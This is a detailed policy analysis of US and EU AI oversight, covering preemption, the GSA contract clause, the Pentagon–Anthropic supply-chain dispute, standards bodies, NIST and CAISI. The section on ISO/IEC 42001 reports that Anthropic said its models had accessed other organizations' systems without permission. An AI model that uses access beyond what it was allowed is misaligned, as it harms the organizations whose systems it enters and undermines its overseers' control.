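The wording of the June draft comes from Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, even though it would have required twice-yearly audits of the largest developers. Stan (2026) covers the Senate proposal in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

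Some state mechanisms are more exposed to federal preemption than others. A federal ban on state laws that target AI development would directly threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would be harder to use against a deception suit, since consumer protection law applies to every business. The White House's March 2026 proposals for Congress would spare state laws on consumer fraud and child protection, as well as state purchasing. An official who wants an AI requirement to survive preemption should therefore base it on one of those powers where possible.

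### One national rule or many state rules

The best argument for a single national rule is that frontier AI is a national problem. A model trained in California can help someone attack a power grid in Ohio, and federal agencies hold classified intelligence that state officials can't see. A national rule would also spare companies from complying with dozens of different laws, which is especially hard for small ones. People in other states also have no vote on the rules that California in effect sets for them.

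The cost argument is weaker for frontier safety laws than for AI laws in general. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put most of their duties on a handful of companies with over $500 million in revenue, and New York rewrote its law to resemble California's. Conflicting rules on chatbots, hiring software or medical advice are a greater burden because thousands of businesses use those products.

When states pass different laws, they can learn from one another's mistakes. New York's shorter reporting deadline will show whether faster reports are more useful or just less complete, and other states can avoid California's narrow definition of an incident. More importantly for durability, having several enforcers provides a backup if one fails. If Congress displaced state laws and the federal agency in charge then lost its staff, nobody would be left to enforce the rules.

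Congress could get most of the benefits of both uniform federal rules and state enforcement. It could set one list of duties for frontier developers and let state attorneys general enforce them alongside a federal agency, as they already can under the federal children's online privacy law. The statute could also let preempted state laws take effect again if the agency stopped doing its job, for example by missing its deadline for reviewing safety frameworks two years in a row. Until then, developers would have one set of rules to follow.

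### How European law reaches American developers

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Since August 2, 2025, providers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

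The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the act.

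For the first year, the Commission couldn't penalize anyone for breaking these duties. On August 2, 2026, it gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

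American users may benefit when testing for Europe reveals a model's dangers, because developers usually build one model for the whole world. But a developer can offer Europeans a different version or nothing at all. In 2024 Meta withheld some models from the EU over regulatory uncertainty. The European Commission must also keep much of what it receives confidential, so American officials and customers won't necessarily see it.

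The EU has also delayed its own rules. Stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, were due to apply in August 2026. European companies lobbied for a pause, the Trump administration attacked EU technology rules as unfair to American firms, and delays at the standards bodies left companies without technical guidance. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and the EU's legislators agreed to it in 2026. The rules for high-risk uses now start in December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, start in August 2028.

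The duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates, and the postponement had to go through the European Parliament and the member governments in public. That compares well with how the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. Still, the first postponement would make a second easier to justify, and the second could cover frontier models. American states and large customers can reduce that risk by requiring developers to give them the same safety documents that developers prepare for the AI Office. Developers would then have to keep producing the documents even if the EU stopped requiring them.

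## Writing oversight into government contracts

Large customers can demand safety documents from developers, and the federal government is the largest customer in the United States, spending roughly $750 billion a year on contracts. Officials can write oversight requirements into those contracts without a new law, because their authority to buy already includes the authority to set terms.

### Why a buyer can demand more than a regulator

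An agency needs a statute to impose a duty on an AI developer by regulation, but it can add duties to a purchase contract if the developer agrees. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court said that the government, like a private business, can choose its suppliers and set the conditions of its purchases. An agency can therefore ask a developer to report any weakening of a model's safeguards as a condition of purchase, even if no statute would let the agency order it to, and a developer that objects can sell to other customers instead.

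This power has limits. The president sets purchasing policy mostly under a 1949 statute meant to make federal buying economical and efficient, so a contract condition needs some connection to good value. When Biden required contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19 in 2021, at least three federal appeals courts ruled against the mandate, largely because they thought the statute didn't authorize it. Requiring a contractor to report that its chatbot has become less accurate is much closer to what the government is paying for. The First Amendment also generally stops officials from cancelling a contract to punish a contractor for its opinions.

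### Building a clause: the GSA example

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can buy from. Its clause (GSAR 552.239-7001) on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, took effect on October 19, 2026. In writing it, GSA had to make several choices that anyone drafting such a clause will face.

A requirement works best when the vendor controls the outcome and the buyer can check it. GSA's AI contract clause mostly protects government data. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause covers chatbots, agents and document tools if an LLM is a material feature and the tool takes in or outputs government data. It doesn't apply if the contractor uses the LLM only in its own internal systems.

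One duty in the clause comes close to addressing catastrophic risk, though that isn't the clause's aim. The contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, makes its output more biased or degrades its performance (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). No federal statute requires developers to report such changes.

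The contract's oversight terms also have to override the vendor's own terms. GSA's clause takes precedence over conflicting company policies, terms of service and click-through agreements. Otherwise a vendor could promise seven days' notice in the contract while its terms of service let it change the product without telling anyone.

Agencies often buy AI from a reseller or consulting firm, so the duties have to reach companies that have no contract with the government. A flow-down term requires the main contractor to impose the same duties on its subcontractors. GSA's clause flows down to companies that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM that processes government data. The Professional Services Council, which represents contractors, had called flow-down unworkable for open-weight developers (PSC 2026). A developer that posts its model for anyone to download may never know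 who is using it.

GSA's one concession on the foreign-control rules is that contractors don't have to pass them on for fully open models, whose developers publish the code and data as well as the weights. The exception doesn't cover models whose developers publish only the weights.

The contractor must notify the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. To show compliance, it provides its flow-down terms (the requirements it passes on to subcontractors), signed statements from subcontractors and records of how it vetted them. Companies produce all of this evidence themselves. GSA reserved the right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, which would give the government an independent check if it has the staff to run them.

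The government can suspend use of the LLM at any time. It can also terminate the contract for cause, in which case the contractor is liable for decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the affected order. But an agency that terminates loses a tool its staff rely on, so it may tolerate small violations. Withholding part of a payment until a missing report arrives would be a more credible threat.

The False Claims Act is a stronger remedy for lies than anything in the clause. A contractor that knowingly uses false information to get paid can owe three times the government's loss. A whistleblower can start the case and keep a share of the money recovered, so enforcement doesn't depend entirely on the agency. However, the Justice Department can ask a court to dismiss the suit.

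An agency that wanted safety evidence as well as data protection could add a term like this:

> Before delivering a new model, the contractor will give the agency the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities. The agency may withhold 10% of each payment while any required result is missing. These duties continue through every extension of the contract and apply to any subcontractor that trains the model.

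### Nine months of drafts

GSA first circulated a draft AI clause in January 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In March it tried to add a version to its main schedule of contracts through a routine update. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) noted that this bypassed the usual rulemaking process. Vendors had two weeks from March 6 to comment, according to the dates in Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), before GSA extended the deadline to April 3. GSA published a new draft in June and asked for comments again.

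The March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered AI in general. The June draft covered only LLMs. It also gave vendors written notice and a chance to fix a problem before termination, and protected their trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). More than 75 comments followed. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the critics of its "unbiased AI principles" and its possible exclusion of open-source models, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. GSA then made these changes:

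| Subject | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs that contractors use internally | Could be covered | Generally excluded |
| Political neutrality | "Unbiased AI principles" and a ban on building in partisan judgments | "Reasonable efforts" to make answers accurate and objective |
| Flow-down | Depended on a subcontractor's role | Only subcontractors that handle government data |
| Vetting AI subcontractors | "Due diligence" | "Best efforts" |
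| Suspending the LLM | Until the vendor fixed performance problems | At any time |

Most of the changes to scope and wording helped vendors, but the last one lets an official suspend one company's model without identifying a performance problem, which makes selective treatment easier. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", even though most of the neutrality language is gone.

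### Memo, class deviation or formal rule

GSA issued the final clause as a class deviation, an authorized departure from its standard purchasing rules for a whole class of contracts. Contracting officers could use it immediately. A formal rulemaking with another round of public comments is supposed to follow, but GSA hasn't set dates. Until then the clause is agency policy, which GSA can rescind.

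| Instrument | Whom it binds | How it starts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memo | Agencies, which then write its terms into contracts | A White House signature | A new memo |
| Class deviation | An agency's buyers, then vendors through their contracts | The agency's approval | The agency's withdrawal |
| Formal rule | Buyers under that regulation, then vendors through their contracts | Usually public notice and comment | Usually another rule |

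A deviation makes sense when an official has only months to act, while a formal rule is an option if there is time to finish it before the next inauguration. Issuing the deviation first and then pursuing the rule gives some protection even if the rule fails.

Signing contracts quickly also helps, because a term already in a contract remains in force if the agency withdraws the policy behind it. GSA planned to add the clause to its main schedule on November 6, and contracts on that schedule can last 20 years with extensions. But the parties can amend a contract by agreement, and a vendor would probably agree to drop an expensive duty. A government shutdown wouldn't cancel the vendor's duties, though the official who receives the vendor's 72-hour notice might be on furlough.

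### What survived in the White House memos

OMB has now issued three rounds of AI instructions to agencies. Of Biden's two 2024 memos, one covered using AI and the other buying it. The buying memo applied to requests for bids from March 23, 2025, only eleven days before Trump's OMB replaced it. But many of the requirements returned in the new memos:

| Requirement | Biden's 2024 memos | Trump's April 2025 memos |
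|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers and governance boards | Included | Kept |
| Public inventories of AI uses | Included | Kept |
| Testing, impact assessments and human oversight for risky uses | Included, for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | Kept, for a single "high-impact" category |
| Limits on vendors' training commercial models on agency data | Included | Kept |
| Specific duty to reduce algorithmic discrimination | Included | Dropped |
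| Preference for American AI | Absent | Added |

As with Biden's main AI order, the parts that survived were either useful to the new administration or backed by a statute. The discrimination duty was more closely tied to Biden's priorities, and its removal matches how the administration has handled discrimination cases elsewhere.

In December 2025, OMB told agencies to add terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality to their LLM contracts, to carry out Trump's order against "woke AI". GSA's first drafts appeared over the next three months. GSA's rules for class deviations allow new language that an executive order or OMB memo requires, according to an April memo (GSA, 2026). This gives both the current president and the next one a fast way to add terms to thousands of contracts.

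### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract term. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could select and attack a target by itself.

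That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

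Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3 he made formal designations under two different statutes:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
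| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude the vendor from national security systems | Exclude it from a wider range of information technology contracts and subcontracts |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | The federal appeals court in Washington, the only court with jurisdiction |
| Latest ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful, September 25 |

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked both directives and the § 3252 designation. On April 8, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic was therefore safe from the wider ban but still shut out of Pentagon contracts.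 The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision in June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

In a final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, without first giving the company a chance to respond. The Pentagon had also broken its own regulations, which call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the assessment instead. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

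Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found that Anthropic lost its place in the supply chain because it refused an essential contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. It also found the notice adequate. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The rulings conflict partly because the courts applied different statutes. "Any person" in one statute can include a domestic vendor with no hostile intent, whereas Lin read "adversary" in the other more narrowly. But the courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted and emphasized different facts about the technology. Lin relied on unrebutted evidence that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The appeals court pointed out that Anthropic trains limits into Claude, and that these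 had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. Both can be true, because a model can refuse a request without anyone controlling it remotely.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott by defense contractors, although Axios' *Judge blocks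 Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### Whose safety limits count

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected leaders should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Commanders can't base plans on a model that might refuse an order, and they can't call the vendor for an exception during an operation. Michael said Anthropic had proposed such calls. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders would face.

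Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do for surveillance. It had offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. At the May hearing, its lawyer said the government could simply decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

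The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to stop a defense contractor from using Claude for unrelated commercial work. Lin found no statute that allowed such a ban. Officials also undermined their own case by threatening to force a company they called a security risk to supply them, and by still seeking a deal with it.

Government purchasing power can reduce safety as easily as improve it. GSA now requires vendors to report weaker guardrails, but the Pentagon requires them to permit every lawful use, which gives vendors willing to drop their limits an advantage in winning its contracts. The September ruling increases the pressure to drop them. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, warned that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply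 chain risk.

Drafters can reduce the danger by stating in the request for bids which vendor limits the agency will accept. The contract can also allow the agency to end the purchase if the parties later disagree about those limits, but bar it from using the disagreement to exclude the vendor more widely. A precedence term like GSA's needs similar care because it can override the usage policies that often contain a vendor's safety limits. None of this would stop a determined president, but it would give the vendor better evidence in court.

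### When a vendor accepts a clause

A vendor that cares only about money will accept a clause when:

federal revenue × profit margin > cost of compliance

The cost includes any penalties the vendor expects to pay. Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $100 million a year. With an assumed profit margin of 20%, the most it could earn is $20 million a year. The other numbers here are also invented:

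| Vendor and clause | Federal revenue per year | Profit before compliance | Cost of compliance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer, incident reports | $100 million | $20 million | $3 million | Accept |
| Small software firm, incident reports | $2 million | $0.4 million | $0.5 million | Decline |
| Large developer, a delay to every worldwide release | $100 million | $20 million | $40 million | Decline |

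The small firm would need $2.5 million in federal sales to break even. Agencies can keep such firms by phasing in duties or exempting small contracts. PSC asked GSA for a phased timeline.

The last row assumes that the developer has $20 billion in annual sales and that the delay loses it 1% of those sales, which reduces its profit by $40 million. The federal contract provides only 0.5% of its sales. If profit margins are the same everywhere, a developer will refuse any clause that loses it a larger share of its sales than the government provides. Federal contracts can therefore pay for reports, tests and a special government version of a model. They are much less likely to change how a company develops models for everyone else, unless states, hospitals and banks demand the same terms.

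An agency also has little leverage when only one vendor has the model it needs. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but also said the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from.

The calculation changes when a company is threatened with losing more than the contract. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". At a 20% margin, losing even $2 billion in revenue would cut profit by $400 million, twenty times what Anthropic could earn from the agreement in a year. Anthropic still refused to give up its limits, saying that doing so would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The calculation is a reasonable guide to how companies will respond to ordinary reporting duties, but not to how they will respond to a clause that conflicts with their founding purpose.

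### Two older tests of durability

Executive Order 11246 shows how long a contract condition can last without becoming a statute. Lyndon Johnson signed it in September 1965. It banned federal contractors from discriminating by race, color, religion or national origin and required them to take active steps toward equal opportunity. Johnson added sex in 1967, and Barack Obama added sexual orientation and gender identity in 2014. The Labor Department could audit companies' hiring and bar them from federal contracts, though it rarely barred any.

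The order survived eight changes of party in the White House. In 1985, some of Ronald Reagan's aides tried to weaken it, but cabinet members and large employers objected. Many of those employers had already built hiring programs around it. Trump revoked the order on January 21, 2025, the day after he returned to office. Contractors' similar duties toward disabled workers and veterans remained, because Congress had put them into statutes in the 1970s.

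Trump's revoking order also uses contracts for the opposite purpose. It requires contractors to certify that they have no diversity programs that violate anti-discrimination law. Contractors that certify this falsely can be sued under the False Claims Act.

Some effects of Johnson's order may outlast it. Conrad Miller's *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017) found that the Black share of employees kept growing at workplaces after they stopped being federal contractors. Miller attributes this partly to better methods of screening applicants. A developer that builds an incident-reporting system for a federal customer might keep it for similar reasons, especially if other customers come to rely on it.

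The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) began with an OMB memo in December 2011, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. It lets a cloud company complete one security review that many agencies can reuse. Private assessors do much of the testing, using published federal standards. Compliance was uneven at first. In 2019, GAO reported that 15 of 24 major agencies sometimes used cloud services without FedRAMP authorization, and one agency used 90 such services.

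FedRAMP had the kind of support that helps reforms last, according to Patashnik's work. Cloud companies that had paid for a review had reason to want their competitors to pay too, assessors earned fees, and agencies avoided repeating the same work. FedRAMP also had few political enemies, so it is an optimistic comparison for AI oversight. A contract term on bias or military use is likely to provoke the kind of opposition that eventually ended Johnson's order.

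FedRAMP approval doesn't protect a vendor in a dispute over terms. Claude received FedRAMP's highest level of authorization in June 2025, less than a year before Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk. The FedRAMP statute also lasts only five years and expires in December 2027 unless Congress renews it. If Congress misses that deadline, OMB could try to keep the program running by memo, which is how it began.

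## Setting technical standards

A contract can require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, but someone still has to decide what counts as an adequate test. Most purchasing officers, judges and insurers could not do that themselves. They can rely instead on technical standards, which describe agreed ways to do things like measure how often a model makes mistakes or assess the risks of a new product.

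### How a standard is made

Most international AI standards come from a committee called SC 42. Two bodies run it jointly: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Each country has one vote, which its national standards body casts. The American vote belongs to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit. A standard normally goes through these stages:

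| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Countries vote on a new topic, usually over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, with four or five of them offering experts |
| Drafting | A working group writes drafts and answers comments | Consensus, meaning no sustained opposition on an important point |
| Enquiry | Countries vote and comment on a full draft for 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating countries in favor, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
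| Final ballot | A yes-or-no vote over eight weeks, which the committee can skip if the enquiry went well | The same |
| Publication | ISO and IEC sell the document | |

The whole process usually takes about three years, and ISO reviews each standard at least every five years after that. The quarter rule makes a standard easier to block than the two-thirds rule alone would. If 30 participating countries vote and nobody else does, 20 votes in favor satisfy the two-thirds rule, but eight against defeat the draft.

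ISO gets its money from membership dues and sales of its documents. It doesn't pay the experts who write those documents, so their employers cover their salaries and travel. As a result, a large company can send several people to every meeting, while a small charity struggles to send one.

NIST drafts its own guidance, asks for comments and decides what to change. Its AI Risk Management Framework took about 18 months and drew on input from more than 240 organizations. This process is faster than an international committee's, but it gives one agency control over the text.

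### How a voluntary standard gains force

Contracts are the most direct route. Since the end of 2017, Pentagon contracts have required companies that handle certain sensitive information to follow a NIST security publication, SP 800-171. NIST can't fine anyone for ignoring it. But in 2025 Raytheon and the company that bought its cybersecurity business paid $8.4 million to settle allegations that Raytheon had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in its contracts, including SP 800-171. AI purchasing is at an earlier stage. In March 2026, NIST announced a partnership with GSA to write guidelines for assessing AI systems before agencies deploy them (NIST, 2026).

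A court can also give a standard force when it decides whether a company was negligent. Judges generally allow either side to use a published standard as evidence of the standard of care, the level of caution the court expects. A company that followed the published standard can still lose. But the standard can be used against companies that never agreed to it, even after the body that wrote it has closed.

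Insurers can require customers to meet a technical standard before selling them a policy, or charge them less if they do. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, is based on this idea.

Finally, an existing law can refer to a standard. A federal statute from the 1990s directs agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies where practical, instead of writing their own. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. A Texas law in force since January 2026 goes further by giving a company a defense if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the "most recent version" of NIST's guidance on generative AI, or with another recognized framework.

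The Texas wording keeps the law up to date, but it also lets NIST change the law's effect without a vote in Texas. The reference to other frameworks gives companies something to follow if NIST's guidance disappears. However, a legislature can remove these references. Colorado's 2024 AI law offered a similar defense, but the legislature replaced the law before it took effect.

### NIST's framework after the change of administration

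The AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides risk management into four functions but sets no passing score. The functions are govern (make people responsible), map (work out how the company will use a system and whom the system could harm), measure (test the system) and manage (act on the results).

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework survived the end of Executive Order 14110 because it did not depend on that order. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) traces the framework to the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which required NIST to create it. The Trump administration's July 2025 action plan encouraged NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST can do this without a vote in Congress because the act leaves most of the wording to the agency. Removing fairness and bias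 would be harder to justify, since Congress named them among the subjects the framework should define.

NIST's older cybersecurity framework shows that this kind of document can survive a change of administration. Barack Obama ordered the framework in 2013, Congress gave NIST a continuing role in it the next year, and Donald Trump told federal agencies to use it in 2017. By then many companies had organized their security programs around it. Cybersecurity was much less divisive than AI bias, though, so the AI framework may not last as well.

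### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has no statute of its own. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it in June 2025, and its name has since changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its mission, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, includes helping industry develop voluntary standards, testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

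| Part of the Center | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Company agreements | Five announced: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Evaluations | More than 40 completed by May |
| Public reports | Paused in June, with at least one apparent exception |
| Leadership | Two directors gone since April; NIST's director is acting head |
| Reporting line | NIST's director on paper, the White House informally |
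| Hiring | None of the six teams was recruiting at the end of September |

The company agreements have lasted best. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs under Biden in 2024, and the Center renegotiated them to fit Trump's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The other three companies joined in May 2026. Developers often give the Center models with some or all of their safeguards removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Officials learn what a model can do before its release, and developers get tests that draw on government expertise. But the agreements are voluntary, so a developer can withhold a model.

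In June, however, officials told the Center to pause its public reports while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House in a letter to let the Center publish where possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. The Center's website does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the Journal's report. One example can't establish a pattern, but reports on foreign models are politically easier to publish than reports on American ones.

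The Center's leadership has been unstable too. Its first director of 2026 reportedly lasted four days. The second, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Bennet (2026) in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in October the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

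According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), critics of the move fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the Center more attention and money. The move might do both, but while the reports stay secret, nobody outside government can tell whether anyone has softened them.

Congress gave the Center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The think tank IFP puts the working budget at about $15 million, including part of a loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43 of them and leave nothing for computing. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes the teams as small. IFP thinks a minimal version of the Center needs $26 million a year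 and a fully equipped one $84 million.

The wording of the budget matters as well as the amount. According to Federal Budget IQ, Congress directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, but "up to" $10 million of its AI money through the Center. The $10 million is only a maximum, so NIST could spend much less through the Center.

In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to write the Center into law and authorize $20 million a year through 2032. Its sponsor, Representative Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill passes, Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Officials could also keep the reports secret unless the law required publication.

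### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organization manages AI. To get a certificate, a company needs an AI policy, people responsible for carrying it out, assessments of risks and effects on people, internal audits, and a way to correct failures. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company has to justify leaving any out. An outside auditor checks all this. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

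The standard doesn't set a minimum level of performance for models. Suppose two companies sell software that summarizes medical records. One accepts serious errors in up to 1% of summaries, and the other accepts up to 10%. Both could be certified if they justify their limits, measure their errors and act when the errors exceed those limits.

Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. The next year it reported that its models had accessed other organizations' systems without permission. A well-run company can still build a model that behaves badly, so this doesn't mean the auditor made a mistake. But a customer who wants to know what a model might do needs test results as well as a certificate.

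The certificate is still useful. A company with a working management system has records of what it knew and who made each decision, which investigators and courts may later need. No American official can repeal the standard, and customers can demand the certificate without government help. Microsoft, for example, asks some of its AI suppliers for it.

### How late standards delayed the EU's AI rules

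CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, set up a joint AI committee called JTC 21 in 2021. Once the European Commission accepts one of the committee's standards and lists it in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the AI Act duties that the standard covers. A company can comply in another way, but then it has to show that its approach meets those duties.

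| Date | Planned or actual event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission formally requested the standards |
| April 30, 2025 | First deadline, later moved to August 2025 |
| October 2025 | With the main drafts unfinished, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have them ready by the end of 2026 |
| August 2, 2026 | Original start of the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| December 2027 | New start of those rules |

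The request came more than a year before the EU finished the act, so the experts began writing standards for a law that was still changing. They also had to turn duties about fundamental rights into technical requirements, which is harder than setting limits for electrical equipment. One emergency measure let the standards bodies skip the final vote on a draft that had passed its enquiry. This saves months but gives members one less chance to object.

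The standards ran at least 18 months late, and the rules for high-risk uses were postponed by 16 months. Lobbying and American pressure contributed to the postponement, but the missing standards gave supporters of the delay a practical reason that was hard to dispute. The Commission first proposed starting the rules when the standards were ready, with a final date in case they never were. The EU's legislators chose fixed dates instead. This was wise, because otherwise anyone who could slow the standards committee could also have delayed the law.

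The duties on general-purpose models avoided this problem. Independent experts wrote the code of practice for these models in less than ten months, with comments from companies and others but no ballot of national bodies. The code came out about ten weeks late, in July 2025, but the duties still took effect that August. A smaller drafting group has less claim to represent everyone, but it can finish before the law applies. The AI Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" if standards are missing or inadequate, though that too takes time.

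### Who writes the standards

Companies provide much of the labor. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it identified in 2025 worked for companies or consultancies, while 9% came from civil society. The EU pays for groups representing consumers, workers and the environment to take part in standards work, but they generally can't vote.

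Membership figures don't show who wins the arguments, because companies disagree with one another and a consultant may have clients on both sides. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed companies for *The New Global Rulers* (2011) and found that European firms tended to have more influence than American ones in ISO and IEC. They attributed this to Europe's better coordinated national bodies.

Commercial interests can also slow a committee down. Timothy Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) found that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical rules, took longer to reach agreement between 1993 and 2003 as the internet became more commercial and participants had more money at stake in the details. Frontier AI companies have far more at stake, so a committee working on limits for their models should expect similar delays.

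The evidence supports the claim that big companies send the most people to standards meetings and can afford to keep participating for years, but not that they dominate the process. This advantage probably matters most for dull decisions that outsiders don't follow, such as whether a test is required or only recommended.

### Are standards bodies protected from politics?

International standards bodies are fairly well protected. A president can't revoke an ISO standard, and because the US member of ISO, ANSI, is a private organization, the government can't simply withdraw the United States from ISO as it can from a treaty organization. Even NIST, a federal agency, has some protection through Congress. The administration proposed cutting NIST's research and standards work by $150 million for fiscal 2026, and Congress refused, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee.

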